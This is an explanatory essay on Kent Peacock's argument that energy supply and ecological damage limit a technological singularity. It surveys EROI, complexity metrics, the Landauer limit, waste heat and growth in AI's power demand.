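# Kent Peacock's "Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity": Energy and Ecological Limits on an Intelligence Explosion

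## What Peacock argues and the ideas he starts from

"Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity" is a chapter by Kent A. Peacock, a philosopher at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, in a 2017 book about the future of artificial intelligence. It is about the technological singularity, a conjectured point at which technical change, driven by machine intelligence, goes beyond what humans can predict or control. Writers on the singularity mostly argue about how fast computers improve and whether they could design their own successors. Peacock asks whether energy and ecology limit any of this. A civilisation that builds computers also has to grow food, mine metals, generate power and shed heat, and it does so inside a biosphere that it is damaging.

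Peacock argues that singularity theorists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil underrate climate change, the loss of species and technology's dependence on a healthy biosphere. In his view, nobody should rely on a hypothetical AI to end the ecological crisis, and societies would do better to foster human ingenuity. This summary, like any division of his case into numbered premises, is a reconstruction based on his other ecological writing, without quotations from the chapter.

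Callaghan, Miller and Yampolskiy edited the book, *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, with Stuart Armstrong, and Springer published it in May 2017. Peacock's fourteen-page chapter is in the middle part, on managing the journey, right after Andrew Majot and Roman Yampolskiy's chapter on diminishing returns to self-improvement in AI. Peacock is an unusual contributor, whose University of Lethbridge profile lists interests in the foundations of physics, quantum logic, Plato and the philosophy of ecology, "especially concerning mutualism and the nature of sustainability". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also lists the climate crisis among his interests.

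### Explosions and accelerating returns

The statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest precise version of the idea in the 1960s. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge considers superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. He thinks ordinary progress, however fast, would only bring a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbs.

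Kurzweil (2006) takes a broader view in *Reinventing humanity*. He describes a future period in which technology changes so fast and deeply that it irreversibly alters human life, with people joining their own brain power to that of their machines. He expects this because of a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend that he finds in technological progress as a whole. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, he predicts an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and a billionfold increase in human intelligence through merging with machines by 2045.

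The mathematics behind the word "singularity" helps put Peacock's objection in context. Let x be technical capability. If capability grows in proportion to itself, dx/dt = kx, growth is exponential, and x doubles at fixed intervals but always remains finite. If each gain also speeds up further gains, a simple model is dx/dt = kx². Its solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting value. This goes to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀), which mathematicians call a singularity.

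Kurzweil's figures, as the historian Michael Bess reports them in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, look more like the second equation than the first. They equate the achievements of the whole twentieth century with twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000. A doubling then takes fourteen years, and the next takes seven. If each interval were half the one before, the series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … would add up to 28, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Bess calls this reasoning absurd and objects that exponential growth cannot last in practice.

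Peacock is right that the growth cannot last, but that alone does little to weaken Kurzweil's argument. In the epilogue of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says he means unimaginably large values, not infinite ones, and compares his singularity to the one inside a black hole, where quantum mechanics rules out true infinities. Growth that levels off after a millionfold rise would still have transformed everything along the way. A critic therefore has to identify something that stops the growth early, or at least slows it. Peacock proposes energy and the biosphere. In the equations, this means k is no longer constant but depends on how much power a society can generate and whether the society still functions.

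The objection is stronger against Kurzweil than against Good. Kurzweil extrapolates a trend that depends on an entire industrial civilisation, so anything that threatens the civilisation threatens the trend. Good's feedback loop could in principle run on one organisation's computers for a few years while forests and ice sheets kept shrinking, so an ecological argument against Good needs an extra premise about timing.

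### Usable energy and the structures that live on it

A society or an animal uses up energy's capacity to do work, not the energy itself, which never disappears. The second law of thermodynamics, which governs this capacity, is that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts would look the same from outside, which is why people often call it disorder. Usable energy, which physicists call free energy, is energy that can still do work. In the simplest case it equals U − TS, where U is the energy, T is the temperature of the surroundings and S is the entropy.

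For example, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂ can turn at most the fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ into work. With steam at 800 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, that is 62.5 joules of work from every 100 joules of heat. With lukewarm water at 310 kelvin, it is only about three. Once the heat has spread into the surroundings, it can do no more work.

Order can still grow in one place, provided that disorder grows faster somewhere else. Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, describes galaxies, organisms and societies as islands of order in a rising sea of disorder, with energy flow as a main driver of their complexity. Chaisson, an astrophysicist, had already linked energy, complexity and the singularity, as Peacock's title does, in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, which appeared in an earlier Springer volume. He writes there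 that energy is as central to life, society and machines as it is to stars.

The chemist Ilya Prigogine named such islands dissipative structures: ordered systems that last only while usable energy flows through them and leaves as waste heat. The standard small example, described in *A Potential Simple Analogous Heat Flow System*, is a pot of oil on a stove. With gentle heating, heat seeps up through still oil. Past a critical temperature, the oil begins to move in regular rolling cells, which carry hot oil up and cooled oil down. When the flame is turned off, the cells vanish. Processes inside any such system, whether a pot, a living cell or a city, always produce entropy. To stay as it is, the system must export entropy as fast as it produces it, which requires a supply of usable energy and somewhere colder to put the heat. The Earth does this with sunlight. It receives radiation from a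 surface at about 5,800 kelvin and sends nearly the same amount of energy back into space at about 255 kelvin, carrying off more than twenty times the entropy that arrived.

Applying this idea to technology requires two cautions. Thermodynamics requires a flow of energy, but it does not determine how large the flow must be for a given amount of order, and much of the dispute about energy and complexity is about that amount. Also, not every ordered thing is a dissipative structure. A crystal keeps its shape without a supply of energy, and so does a hard disk in a drawer. If a power grid failed, the designs and software would survive for some time, but the running, repair and replacement of machines would stop, along with all the human work involved.

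Peacock was using these ideas about living systems well before he wrote on the singularity. His chapter "Ecosystems" appeared in 2008 in a companion to the philosophy of biology. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists its section headings, which include "Ecosystems as Symbiotic Units" followed by "Ecosystems as Dissipative Structures". Symbiosis, the close living-together of different organisms, adds something that physics leaves out. In mutualism, the form that interests Peacock most, each side benefits. A parasite can be a dissipative structure until its host dies, and nothing in thermodynamics counts against it. But an ecologist who asks about sustainability will object, because the parasite is destroying the source of its own supply.

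Peacock had already drawn the lesson for human beings in *Symbiosis and the Ecological Role of Philosophy* (1999), where he defends the American conservationist Aldo Leopold's view that ethics is, biologically, the specifically human form of symbiosis. He writes there that the crucial question of the age is whether humans can live in symbiosis with the global environment. The 2008 chapter also has a section on sceptical critiques of ecosystem theory. If an ecosystem is only a loose gathering of species that happen to share a place, then "a healthy biosphere" is a vague phrase, and a premise that rests on it is vague too. But the premise needs only the fact that agriculture, fresh water and a tolerable climate depend on living systems that people can damage.

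### The argument in five steps

The five steps of the argument below are all reconstructions, and Peacock's other work supports some more than others.

1. Advanced technology belongs to a complex society, meaning one with many specialised parts and roles and arrangements to coordinate them, and such a society needs a steady flow of usable energy. This carries the idea of a dissipative structure over from ecosystems to societies. It is safe as long as it claims only that some flow is necessary. That the flow must grow as complexity grows is a further claim, which the archaeologist Joseph Tainter has done most to develop.

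2. The cost of obtaining energy and the heat that its use leaves behind both limit that flow. Wells, dams and solar panels take energy to build, so a society lives on the surplus. In one undated paper on PhilPeople Peacock puts peak oil, the expected high point of world oil production, at the head of a list of looming catastrophes, so the worry about supply is certainly his. The heat limit follows from the second law, but whether it matters at any realistic scale is a question of numbers.

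3. Technology depends on a healthy biosphere. Of all the steps this is the one most plainly continuous with his earlier philosophy. A chip factory needs clean water and thousands of trained people, who need food, and a government able to keep the peace. On the symbiotic view an industrial society that degrades these things is behaving like the parasite.

4. Ecological damage may come before a singularity could repair it. Here the argument leaves thermodynamics and becomes a claim about dates. Peacock's later papers show how near he thinks the danger is. *A Different Kind of Rigor* (2018) takes the collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet as its case study and asks why climate scientists are reluctant to speak about extreme outcomes.

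5. So nobody should count on a singularity as a rescue.

The conclusion is about what to rely on, and it needs weaker support than it may seem to. Suppose that a society could avert a loss L by acting now at a cost C, and that with probability p an AI will arrive in time and avert the loss for free. Waiting makes sense only if (1 − p)L is smaller than C. If the loss is twenty times the cost, even someone who is 90 per cent sure of the rescue should act now, since the expected loss from waiting is still twice the cost. Step 4 therefore needs only the word "may". An opponent has to argue that rescue is close to certain, that the damage is modest, or that acting now is very expensive. An opponent could also argue that building the AI is itself the best way to act, which the calculation leaves out because it treats the AI as something that arrives on its own.

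Others have reached a similar conclusion without appealing to ecology. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post that Callaghan and his fellow editors reprinted in the same volume, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that superintelligent AI may exist in a century, but denies that this removes the need to deal with war, poverty, disease or climate change. He wrote the post in response to Kurzweil's 2005 book, and his sense of the timing dates from that period. His practical point holds regardless of the timing, as long as p is well short of one.

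Peacock is open to technical remedies. *As Much as Possible, as Soon As Possible* (2022) argues that technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air are almost certainly necessary to avoid the worst of climate change. It also takes seriously a worry similar to his own about the singularity, that the promise of future carbon removal will become an excuse not to cut emissions now.

### Impossible, slowed or too late

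The claim that "energy limits the singularity" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Physics would forbid an intelligence explosion only if the laws of nature limited machine intelligence to a level low enough to stop the process before it became dramatic. The second law of thermodynamics does not set such a limit by itself. It only requires that a running computer have a supply of usable energy and a place to put its heat.

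Or it could mean that energy supply slows an explosion down, because power stations and grids take years to build and machines that wait for electricity improve later than they otherwise would. Writers sometimes word this claim as if it were the stronger one. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (2014) models the growth of the internet and its power use, and concludes that reaching the singularity in the near future is "impossible". But the paper applies this conclusion only to current technology, and proposes data-centre computers that would use far less power and so remove the obstacle. Since better hardware could remove this limit, it is a limit on speed. How severe the limit is also depends on what people mean by "singularity", as the futurist Anders Sandberg observes in *Energy requirements of the singularity*. He lists nine meanings, among them accelerating change, an intelligence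 explosion and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Accelerating change need not require ever more energy if efficiency improves faster than activity grows.

The remaining possibility is that an intelligence explosion could happen and would help, but that serious, hard-to-reverse ecological damage would come first. On this view, the date of that damage, t_d, comes before the date at which AI could repair it, t_s. Physics does not settle the order, and the two dates may not be independent. *Save 2050* (2026) suggests that crises in AI, urban growth and the environment may occur in the same historical period because shared flows of energy, matter and money link them, though it calls the overlap of the AI and urban crises plausible but not established. Like the works by Aaronson and Sandberg, it is not a reply to Peacock.

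Peacock's argument, as reconstructed, supports the claim that help would come too late. Its conclusion warns against relying on a singularity, and that warning would be pointless if physics ruled one out. His climate papers of 2018 and 2022 are also about urgency. The attribution rests on how well the claim fits this conclusion and those papers, and the words "energy" and "complexity" in his title would suit a claim about slowing just as well. Slowing would also support the claim about lateness, because anything that delays t_s, such as a power shortage or a society too strained to keep its laboratories open, makes it likelier that the damage comes first. The premises about energy therefore matter to Peacock even if they fall far short of proving an explosion impossible.

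## Whether greater complexity always needs more energy

The disputed part of Peacock's first step is the claim that a society or machine must take in more energy each time it becomes more complex.

### Complexity as a way of solving problems

Tainter, who studies why societies collapse, sees social complexity as a way of solving problems. People who live close together have to organise their food supply, keep order and defend themselves, which they do by adding specialists, officials and rules. Taylor and Tainter (2016) argue in *The Nexus of Population, Energy, Innovation, and Complexity* that complexity requires energy, so more complex societies need more of it per head. This can become a cycle in which cheap energy lets a population grow, crowding creates new problems, and the complexity that solves them needs still more energy.

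The returns on complexity also fall. A district might dig its first irrigation canal through its best land. The tenth canal waters poor land, and by then the district needs a water office to settle disputes over the other nine. Past some point, an extra unit of complexity uses more resources than it brings in, even if it solves a real problem. Taylor and Tainter find the same pattern in fossil fuels, where people use the best deposits first, and in innovation, where research becomes more elaborate and yields less per unit of effort.

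If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, Good's feedback loop slows. But an intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers, and their total output can rise even if each one produces less. Diminishing returns alone do not show which effect is larger.

Taylor and Tainter's own figures make a constant ratio of energy to complexity hard to defend. A person needs 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories of food a day, and energy use per person in the United States peaked in the mid-1970s at about a hundred times that. Since then, Americans have built the internet and much else while using less energy per person. This is partly because they import goods whose manufacture uses energy abroad, so the peak does not refute Tainter.

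His account is stronger as a description of what computers depend on. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, apply it to the digital industry. They note that digital devices contain up to 50 chemical elements and that the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Even an AI laboratory with very capable software cannot make its own hardware from scratch.

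### The energy cost of energy

Energy return on investment (EROI) is the gross energy obtained from a source, G, divided by the energy used to obtain it, I. The energy left for everything else is G − I, and its share of the gross is (G − I)/G = 1 − 1/EROI.

| EROI | Share left for other uses | Gross energy needed to leave 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 101 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 3 | 67% | 150 |
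| 1.5 | 33% | 300 |

When EROI falls from 100 to 10, the share of gross energy left for society drops by only nine percentage points, from 99% to 90%. A fall from 3 to 1.5 halves that share, so the energy industry has to double its gross output to leave society with the same amount. Researchers call the curve relating this share to EROI the net energy cliff. Norway and Cavalié (2026), in *What Do EROIs Measure?*, put the start of the steep part at an EROI of about 10 to 15.

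A fuel's position on the curve depends on how much of its supply chain the analyst counts. In *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers*, Murphy, Raugei and colleagues (2022) reviewed published estimates and recalculated them at the point of use, which adds the energy used for refining and transport. One shale gas estimate fell from 83 at the well to 5.2. The median for oil was 4.2, which leaves 76 per cent of the energy for other uses. Solar, wind and hydroelectric power came out at ten or above, partly because Murphy and colleagues count each unit of electricity as the fuel that a power station would burn to make it. At an assumed efficiency of 30 per cent, this multiplies the raw ratio by 3.3.

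Energy still has to pass through a device such as an engine, lamp or boiler before it is useful. Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, therefore multiply the EROI of delivered fuel by how efficiently people use it. This lowers the EROI of fossil fuels as a whole from 8.5 to 3.5. The figure for oil products falls to 2.0 because vehicle engines waste so much energy. Electric devices waste less, so solar and wind need a delivered EROI of only about 4.6 to match the fossil average. Published estimates for both exceed that, even after allowing for storage and for power the grid cannot use.

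Beck (2026), in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, is much less hopeful. He starts from similar values, 15 to 25 for solar installations in central Europe, and then accounts for the energy needed to make the supply reliable. A fleet of 80 per cent wind and 20 per cent solar has an EROI of 10.7 to 16.0 if the supply need not be reliable. With seasonal storage as hydrogen, the EROI falls to between 3.4 and 7.7. With 24 hours of batteries, it falls to between 0.7 and 2.3, so the system may consume more energy than it delivers. These are benchmark cases, and Beck does not present them as the designs an engineer would choose. His ratio also gives electricity no credit for its efficiency in use, and that efficiency is the main reason Aramendia and colleagues need an EROI of only 4.6. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count and how much storage to assume.

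Analysts disagree even about the formula for EROI. Suppose that an oilfield delivers 90 units of energy, burns another 10 units of its own output to run its pumps and uses 10 units' worth of equipment from outside. The EROI is 90/10, or 9, if the pump energy counts as a production loss, and 90/20, or 4.5, if it counts as an investment. Norway and Cavalié favour the first method because it tracks what society receives, and they warn that the choice can put the same system on either side of the cliff.

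This makes a minimum EROI for civilisation hard to use as a premise. Beck cites estimates that an industrial society needs an EROI of about 7 to 10. Industrial society runs on fossil fuels, whose global EROI is within that range on delivery, at 8.5, but below it at the useful stage, at 3.5.

The historical record is more informative than any threshold. Aramendia and colleagues find that between 1971 and 2020 the EROI of delivered fossil fuels fell from 9.6 to 8.5, while the useful-stage figure rose from 2.9 to 3.5 because people used the fuel more efficiently. Modern computing developed during those decades despite the declining return on delivered fuels. The next few decades could be harder. Delannoy, Auzanneau and colleagues, in *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way*, expect a rapid build-out of renewables to lower the return of the whole energy system temporarily, because wind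 turbines and solar panels need most of their energy input up front. That could slow an intelligence explosion by leaving less energy for data centres, but it is far from enough to prevent one.

### Energy per gram

Tainter's thesis would be easier to test if someone could measure complexity. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, proposes measuring it by energy rate density, which is the power flowing through a system divided by the system's mass. The Sun gives off 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 ergs per second per gram. In Chaisson's figures, animals average about 40,000, the human brain about 150,000 (15 watts per kilogram), and human society about 500,000. This ranking matches most people's intuitions about complexity and roughly follows the order in which these things appeared.

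Chaisson calculates the figure for society by dividing humanity's 18 terawatts by the mass of human bodies, leaving out buildings and roads. Including them would make the figure much lower, since a city weighs far more than its inhabitants.

In *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, the physician Ken Solis (2023) lists more cases where Chaisson's scale gives odd results. One common soil bacterium can reach 10 million on the scale, against 900 for an average plant and about 100,000 for a person riding a bicycle. The Milky Way scores lower than the Sun, although it contains the Sun and billions of other stars. A Pentium II chip from 1999 scores 10¹¹, several hundred thousand times the figure for the brain, and Chaisson accepts that the chip is in this sense more complex. Solis objects that the argument is circular, because Chaisson never checks his scale against an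 independent measure of complexity. He also points out that the figures count total energy, including waste, so an efficient system looks simpler than a wasteful one that does the same job.

Chaisson claims only a broad trend, with exceptions, and such a trend may well exist across fourteen billion years. But it can't support Peacock's first step. If complexity just means energy flow per gram, then "more complexity needs more energy per gram" is true by definition, and we can't infer from it whether a cleverer machine needs more power. Chaisson himself doesn't treat the trend as a limit, either. He thinks new forms of complexity will inevitably overtake humans, and sees a technological singularity as one more milestone in a long series.

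### Is complexity already peaking?

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks the series is about to slow down. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) begins with cream in a cup of coffee. The mixture is easy to describe when the cream sits on top or has fully mixed in, but hard to describe in between, when the cream swirls through the coffee. Modis therefore defines complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, C = dS/dt. If entropy follows an S-shaped curve, complexity rises to a peak in the middle and then declines.

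To find the peak, Modis lists 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, drawn from thirteen sources. He assumes that all matter equally and scores each as one divided by the number of years until the next. The Industrial Revolution came 123 years before the cluster that includes modern physics and the motor car, so it scores 0.008. That cluster came 50 years before the one that includes DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, so it scores 0.020. The DNA cluster scores 0.022 because the internet followed 45 years later. The scores had been climbing fast but then almost levelled off, which fits an S-curve better than an exponential.

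Modis says the two curves fit about equally well except at the latest point, so his peak depends heavily on one interval, which in turn depends on how he groups events. His cluster for around 1950 counts the Second World War, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik as one milestone. Another historian might split it in two, which would shrink the gaps and raise the scores.

The forecasts are just as sensitive to the choice of milestones. Continued exponential growth would have brought five more milestones between 2009 and 2021. Modis sees none, and his S-curve puts the next two at about 2033 and 2078. He suggests the first could be a cluster of advances that includes AI. But if the arrival of capable language models in 2022 counts as a milestone, which is easier to defend in late 2026 than it was when he wrote, then the internet, which Modis dates to 1995, scores 1/27, or 0.037. That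 is the highest value so far, and it would mean complexity is still rising. The curve gives only dates, so someone has to choose the events. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, one of the thirteen sources, proposed that human activity would devastate species and the environment at the next milestone and that humans would disappear at the one after.

Modis's calculation doesn't use any energy figures. If he is right, complexity will stop growing however much energy is available, which would be a separate objection to the singularity from Peacock's.

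### How much energy each addition takes

In the past, rising complexity seemed to need a rising flow of energy. LePoire asks in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* whether that will continue, and no law requires it to. Let C be the amount of complexity, or computation, and e the energy per second that sustains each unit. The power needed is P = eC. When C grows, P also rises unless e falls by at least the same factor. The Landauer limit, the least heat released when a computer erases a bit, sets a floor for ordinary computing, but e can fall until it reaches that floor. If C grows tenfold while e drops to a twentieth, the power needed is halved.

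Energy use and intelligence are only loosely related in brains. In Chaisson's data, a mouse's brain uses about 100,000 ergs per second per gram and a human's 150,000, and the figure stays roughly constant across a thousandfold range of mammalian brain sizes. The human brain takes 20 to 25 per cent of the body's energy, though it makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass. But that is just 21 watts or so, and Solis estimates that the extra energy used for thinking is at most 5 per cent of the brain's total.

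In computer chips, e falls within a few years, because each generation has generally done more calculations per joule than the one before. If a new chip does ten times as many calculations as its predecessor on twice the power, it uses 80 per cent less energy per calculation. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that the workload of data centres rose by 340 per cent while their energy use rose by 20 to 70 per cent. Their energy use per unit of work therefore fell by between 61 and 73 per cent.

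Total energy use still went up in both examples, and a defender of Peacock can fairly reply that it usually does. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had accompanied higher coal consumption in Britain, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. This is an extreme case of the rebound effect, in which people respond to an efficiency gain by using more. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency improves, and demand is elastic, meaning it responds to price.

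Whether greater efficiency reduces energy use depends on how elastic demand is. Suppose that efficiency doubles and the price of a computation halves. If buyers then want 1.4 times as much computation, energy use falls by 30 per cent. If they want twice as much, it stays the same, and if they want three times as much, it rises by half. Delannoy and colleagues report that typical estimates of the rebound across whole economies are over 50 per cent, so more than half of the expected saving disappears. The rebound must exceed 100 per cent to produce Jevons's result, a rise in energy use.

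AI may be a case where greater efficiency increases total energy use. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) likewise concludes that better hardware and algorithms appear to have increased demand for computing. Neither finding shows how much demand would have grown without these gains, at a time when companies were competing to build larger models.

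The rebound effect describes how buyers behave, so it cannot turn Peacock's first step into a law of nature. It is also an odd limit on machine intelligence, because a company that spends every efficiency gain on more computation ends up with a far more capable machine as well as a larger electricity bill. The effect better supports Peacock's ecological premises, because it gives a reason to expect AI's demands on the biosphere to keep growing even as each computation becomes cheaper.

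## How far physics and power supply limit machine intelligence

A company can't keep using its efficiency gains to do more computation forever, because ordinary computing needs a minimum amount of energy and the Earth can shed only so much heat at a tolerable temperature. The second step of Peacock's argument depends on how near these limits are, and on whether electricity runs short long before either limit matters.

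### The least energy a computation can use

The Landauer limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, this means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit.

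AI chips use far more energy than this limit. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a unit of computing capacity, draws about 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 240 million times the limit for erasing one bit. But each operation involves thousands of logic gates and erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses 240,000 times the limit.

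According to Koomey's law, as given in Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI*, computations per joule double about every 1.57 years. On that trend, Sandberg expected computers to reach the Landauer limit around 2048. The guess of a thousand bits gives almost the same date, since a factor of 240,000 is about 18 doublings, which would take 28 years from 2022, or until 2050. Efficiency can still improve a lot, but at the old pace it would perhaps reach the limit within a few decades.

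The limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle avoid it. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. When the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, and losing that information releases heat. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Nobody has yet made reversible chips that compete with ordinary ones, and Sandberg points out that even reversible computers would have to erase some information to correct bits that flip by accident and to clear new memory before using it. Reversible circuits also waste the least energy when they run slowly, so doing the same work in the same time would take more hardware.

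On Earth, cooling the chips doesn't get around the limit. Erasing a bit releases less heat at a low temperature, but a refrigerator then has to pump that heat up to the temperature of the surroundings, and the minimum work this takes equals the energy saved.

### What the brain's energy use shows

Comparisons with the brain have been poor guides to what AI would need. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, to whom Sandberg was replying, estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity uses. The answer depends almost entirely on how many operations per second the brain is assumed to perform, and published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. One widely used estimate is 10¹⁵. An H100 reaches that on 700 watts, which is 35 times the brain's 20 watts but about 14 billion times less than Krauss's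 figure. A computer that performs as many operations as a brain may still not think as well.

It isn't clear how efficient the brain is. At body temperature, 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second under the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If each synapse performs as many operations as a detailed simulation of it, about a million a second, the brain is within a factor of ten of that limit. But Sandberg also cites a model in which a neuron erases about one bit each time it fires. In that model, the brain erases only about 10¹¹ bits a second and uses nearly a hundred billion times the minimum energy. Human intelligence runs on 20 watts, but it might be possible with much less.

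The roboticist Alan Winfield is more pessimistic. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, he conjectures that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system itself uses. He estimates that simulating a nematode worm's nervous system takes about 2,000 times the energy of the living worm, and that AlphaGo used about 50,000 times as much energy as Lee Sedol when it beat him at Go in 2016. The second figure looks too high, because it implies that AlphaGo drew about five megawatts.

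Winfield also estimates the energy needed to breed a human-level AI by artificial evolution. Simulating and testing one creature with a brain as complex as ours would take about 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). He assumes, very optimistically, that a million such tests would be enough to cover all the generations, populations and failed runs. The total is 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate.

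This is a good reason not to evolve an AI from scratch. Developers instead train neural networks by calculating how each connection should change to reduce the error, which takes far less computation than testing random variants. A machine also doesn't have to simulate a person to do a person's work. Sandberg gives the example of adding a list of a thousand numbers, which takes a person about an hour and a computer almost no time or energy.

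### The heat that computing leaves behind

However efficient computers become, the energy they use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Radiated power rises as the fourth power of temperature, so a 1 per cent rise in temperature increases it by about 4 per cent. Turning this round gives the warming from a small amount of added heat:

ΔT ≈ (T/4) × (added heat / absorbed sunlight)

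If T is the Earth's radiating temperature of 255 kelvin, added heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight warms the planet by about 0.6 kelvin. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use the surface temperature of 288 kelvin, which gives 0.7 kelvin. Feedbacks would change the result. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

At present the effect is tiny. Human energy use averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. For that energy use, the formula gives about a hundredth of a degree of warming.

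The amount of heat added also depends on the source of the energy. A fusion reactor, like a coal or uranium plant, releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel, so all of it is extra heat. A solar panel mostly collects sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat only because it reflects less light back into space than the surface it covers. In Balbi and Lingam's equation, a perfectly black panel over a surface that reflects 30 per cent of sunlight adds 0.3 units of heat for each unit it absorbs.

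That is a best case, because it treats all the absorbed light as useful power. If the panel turns only 20 per cent of the light into electricity, it adds 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. A fusion plant that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 units. Real panels often add less than 1.5 units, because much of the ground they cover is already fairly dark.

Balbi and Lingam then ask how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use. They estimate that 6 kelvin of warming might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that a planet starts to lose its water at 42 kelvin. With growth of about 1 per cent a year, they find that a planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth. By the same formula, warming reaches 6 kelvin when energy use equals about 8 per cent of the sunlight a planet absorbs. Humanity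 would reach that level about 600 years from now at 1 per cent growth, or 300 years at 2 per cent. They are studying planets in general and don't predict that growth will continue, and they also consider civilisations that slow down, collapse or expand into space.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if energy use grows by 15 per cent a year, waste heat will bring the Earth to the boiling point of water in 67 years. But 15 per cent is their growth rate for AI's electricity, and the calculation applies it to all the energy the world uses. By their own figures, AI starts at about one four-hundredth of that total and would take 40 years to grow to match it, which adds 40 years to the 67. Even by this later date, energy use would have to grow 22,000-fold, to more than all the sunlight reaching the Earth, so most of it would have to come from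 something like fusion. Nachtrieb and Smith also list things that could slow growth sooner, including the price of electricity.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. They say AI could delay this by saving more energy elsewhere than it uses, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships, although they expect people to use the savings for further growth. They never give a value for E_limit, their term for the Earth's tolerance for heat, so readers can't check the "coming decades" estimate without other figures.

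### Counting the doublings

AI's power use could double roughly 15 times before it reached 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. *AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, puts AI's worldwide power use at tens of gigawatts in July 2026. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and 1 per cent of that is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is 40,000 times a working figure of 30 gigawatts for AI. Starting from 10 gigawatts, the lower bound in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, adds fewer than two doublings.

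At 15 per cent growth a year, power use doubles every five years, so 15 doublings take about 76 years. If it doubled every ten months, as the record for power use at a single site has done since mid-2024, 15 doublings would take about 13 years. At this faster rate, AI would use as much energy after nine or ten doublings, or about eight years, as all of humanity uses today for every purpose. By the end of the 13 years, it would need about 60 times that. Power supply would run short well before the heat became a problem, so supply is the limit that matters for now.

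The heat limit also applies only to heat released on Earth. Data centres in orbit would avoid it, though cooling is difficult in a vacuum. Zhu and Zhu note that an orbiting site drawing gigawatts would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reply to arguments of this kind. They ask whether AI that can replace human workers could make the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year, and they think it "very unlikely" (a 1 to 10 per cent chance) that physical limits would prevent this. Humans use about 0.01 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, which leaves room for growth by a factor of 10,000. They also think that 10⁴⁰ arithmetic operations a year are feasible on Earth, enough to run 10¹⁷ virtual workers.

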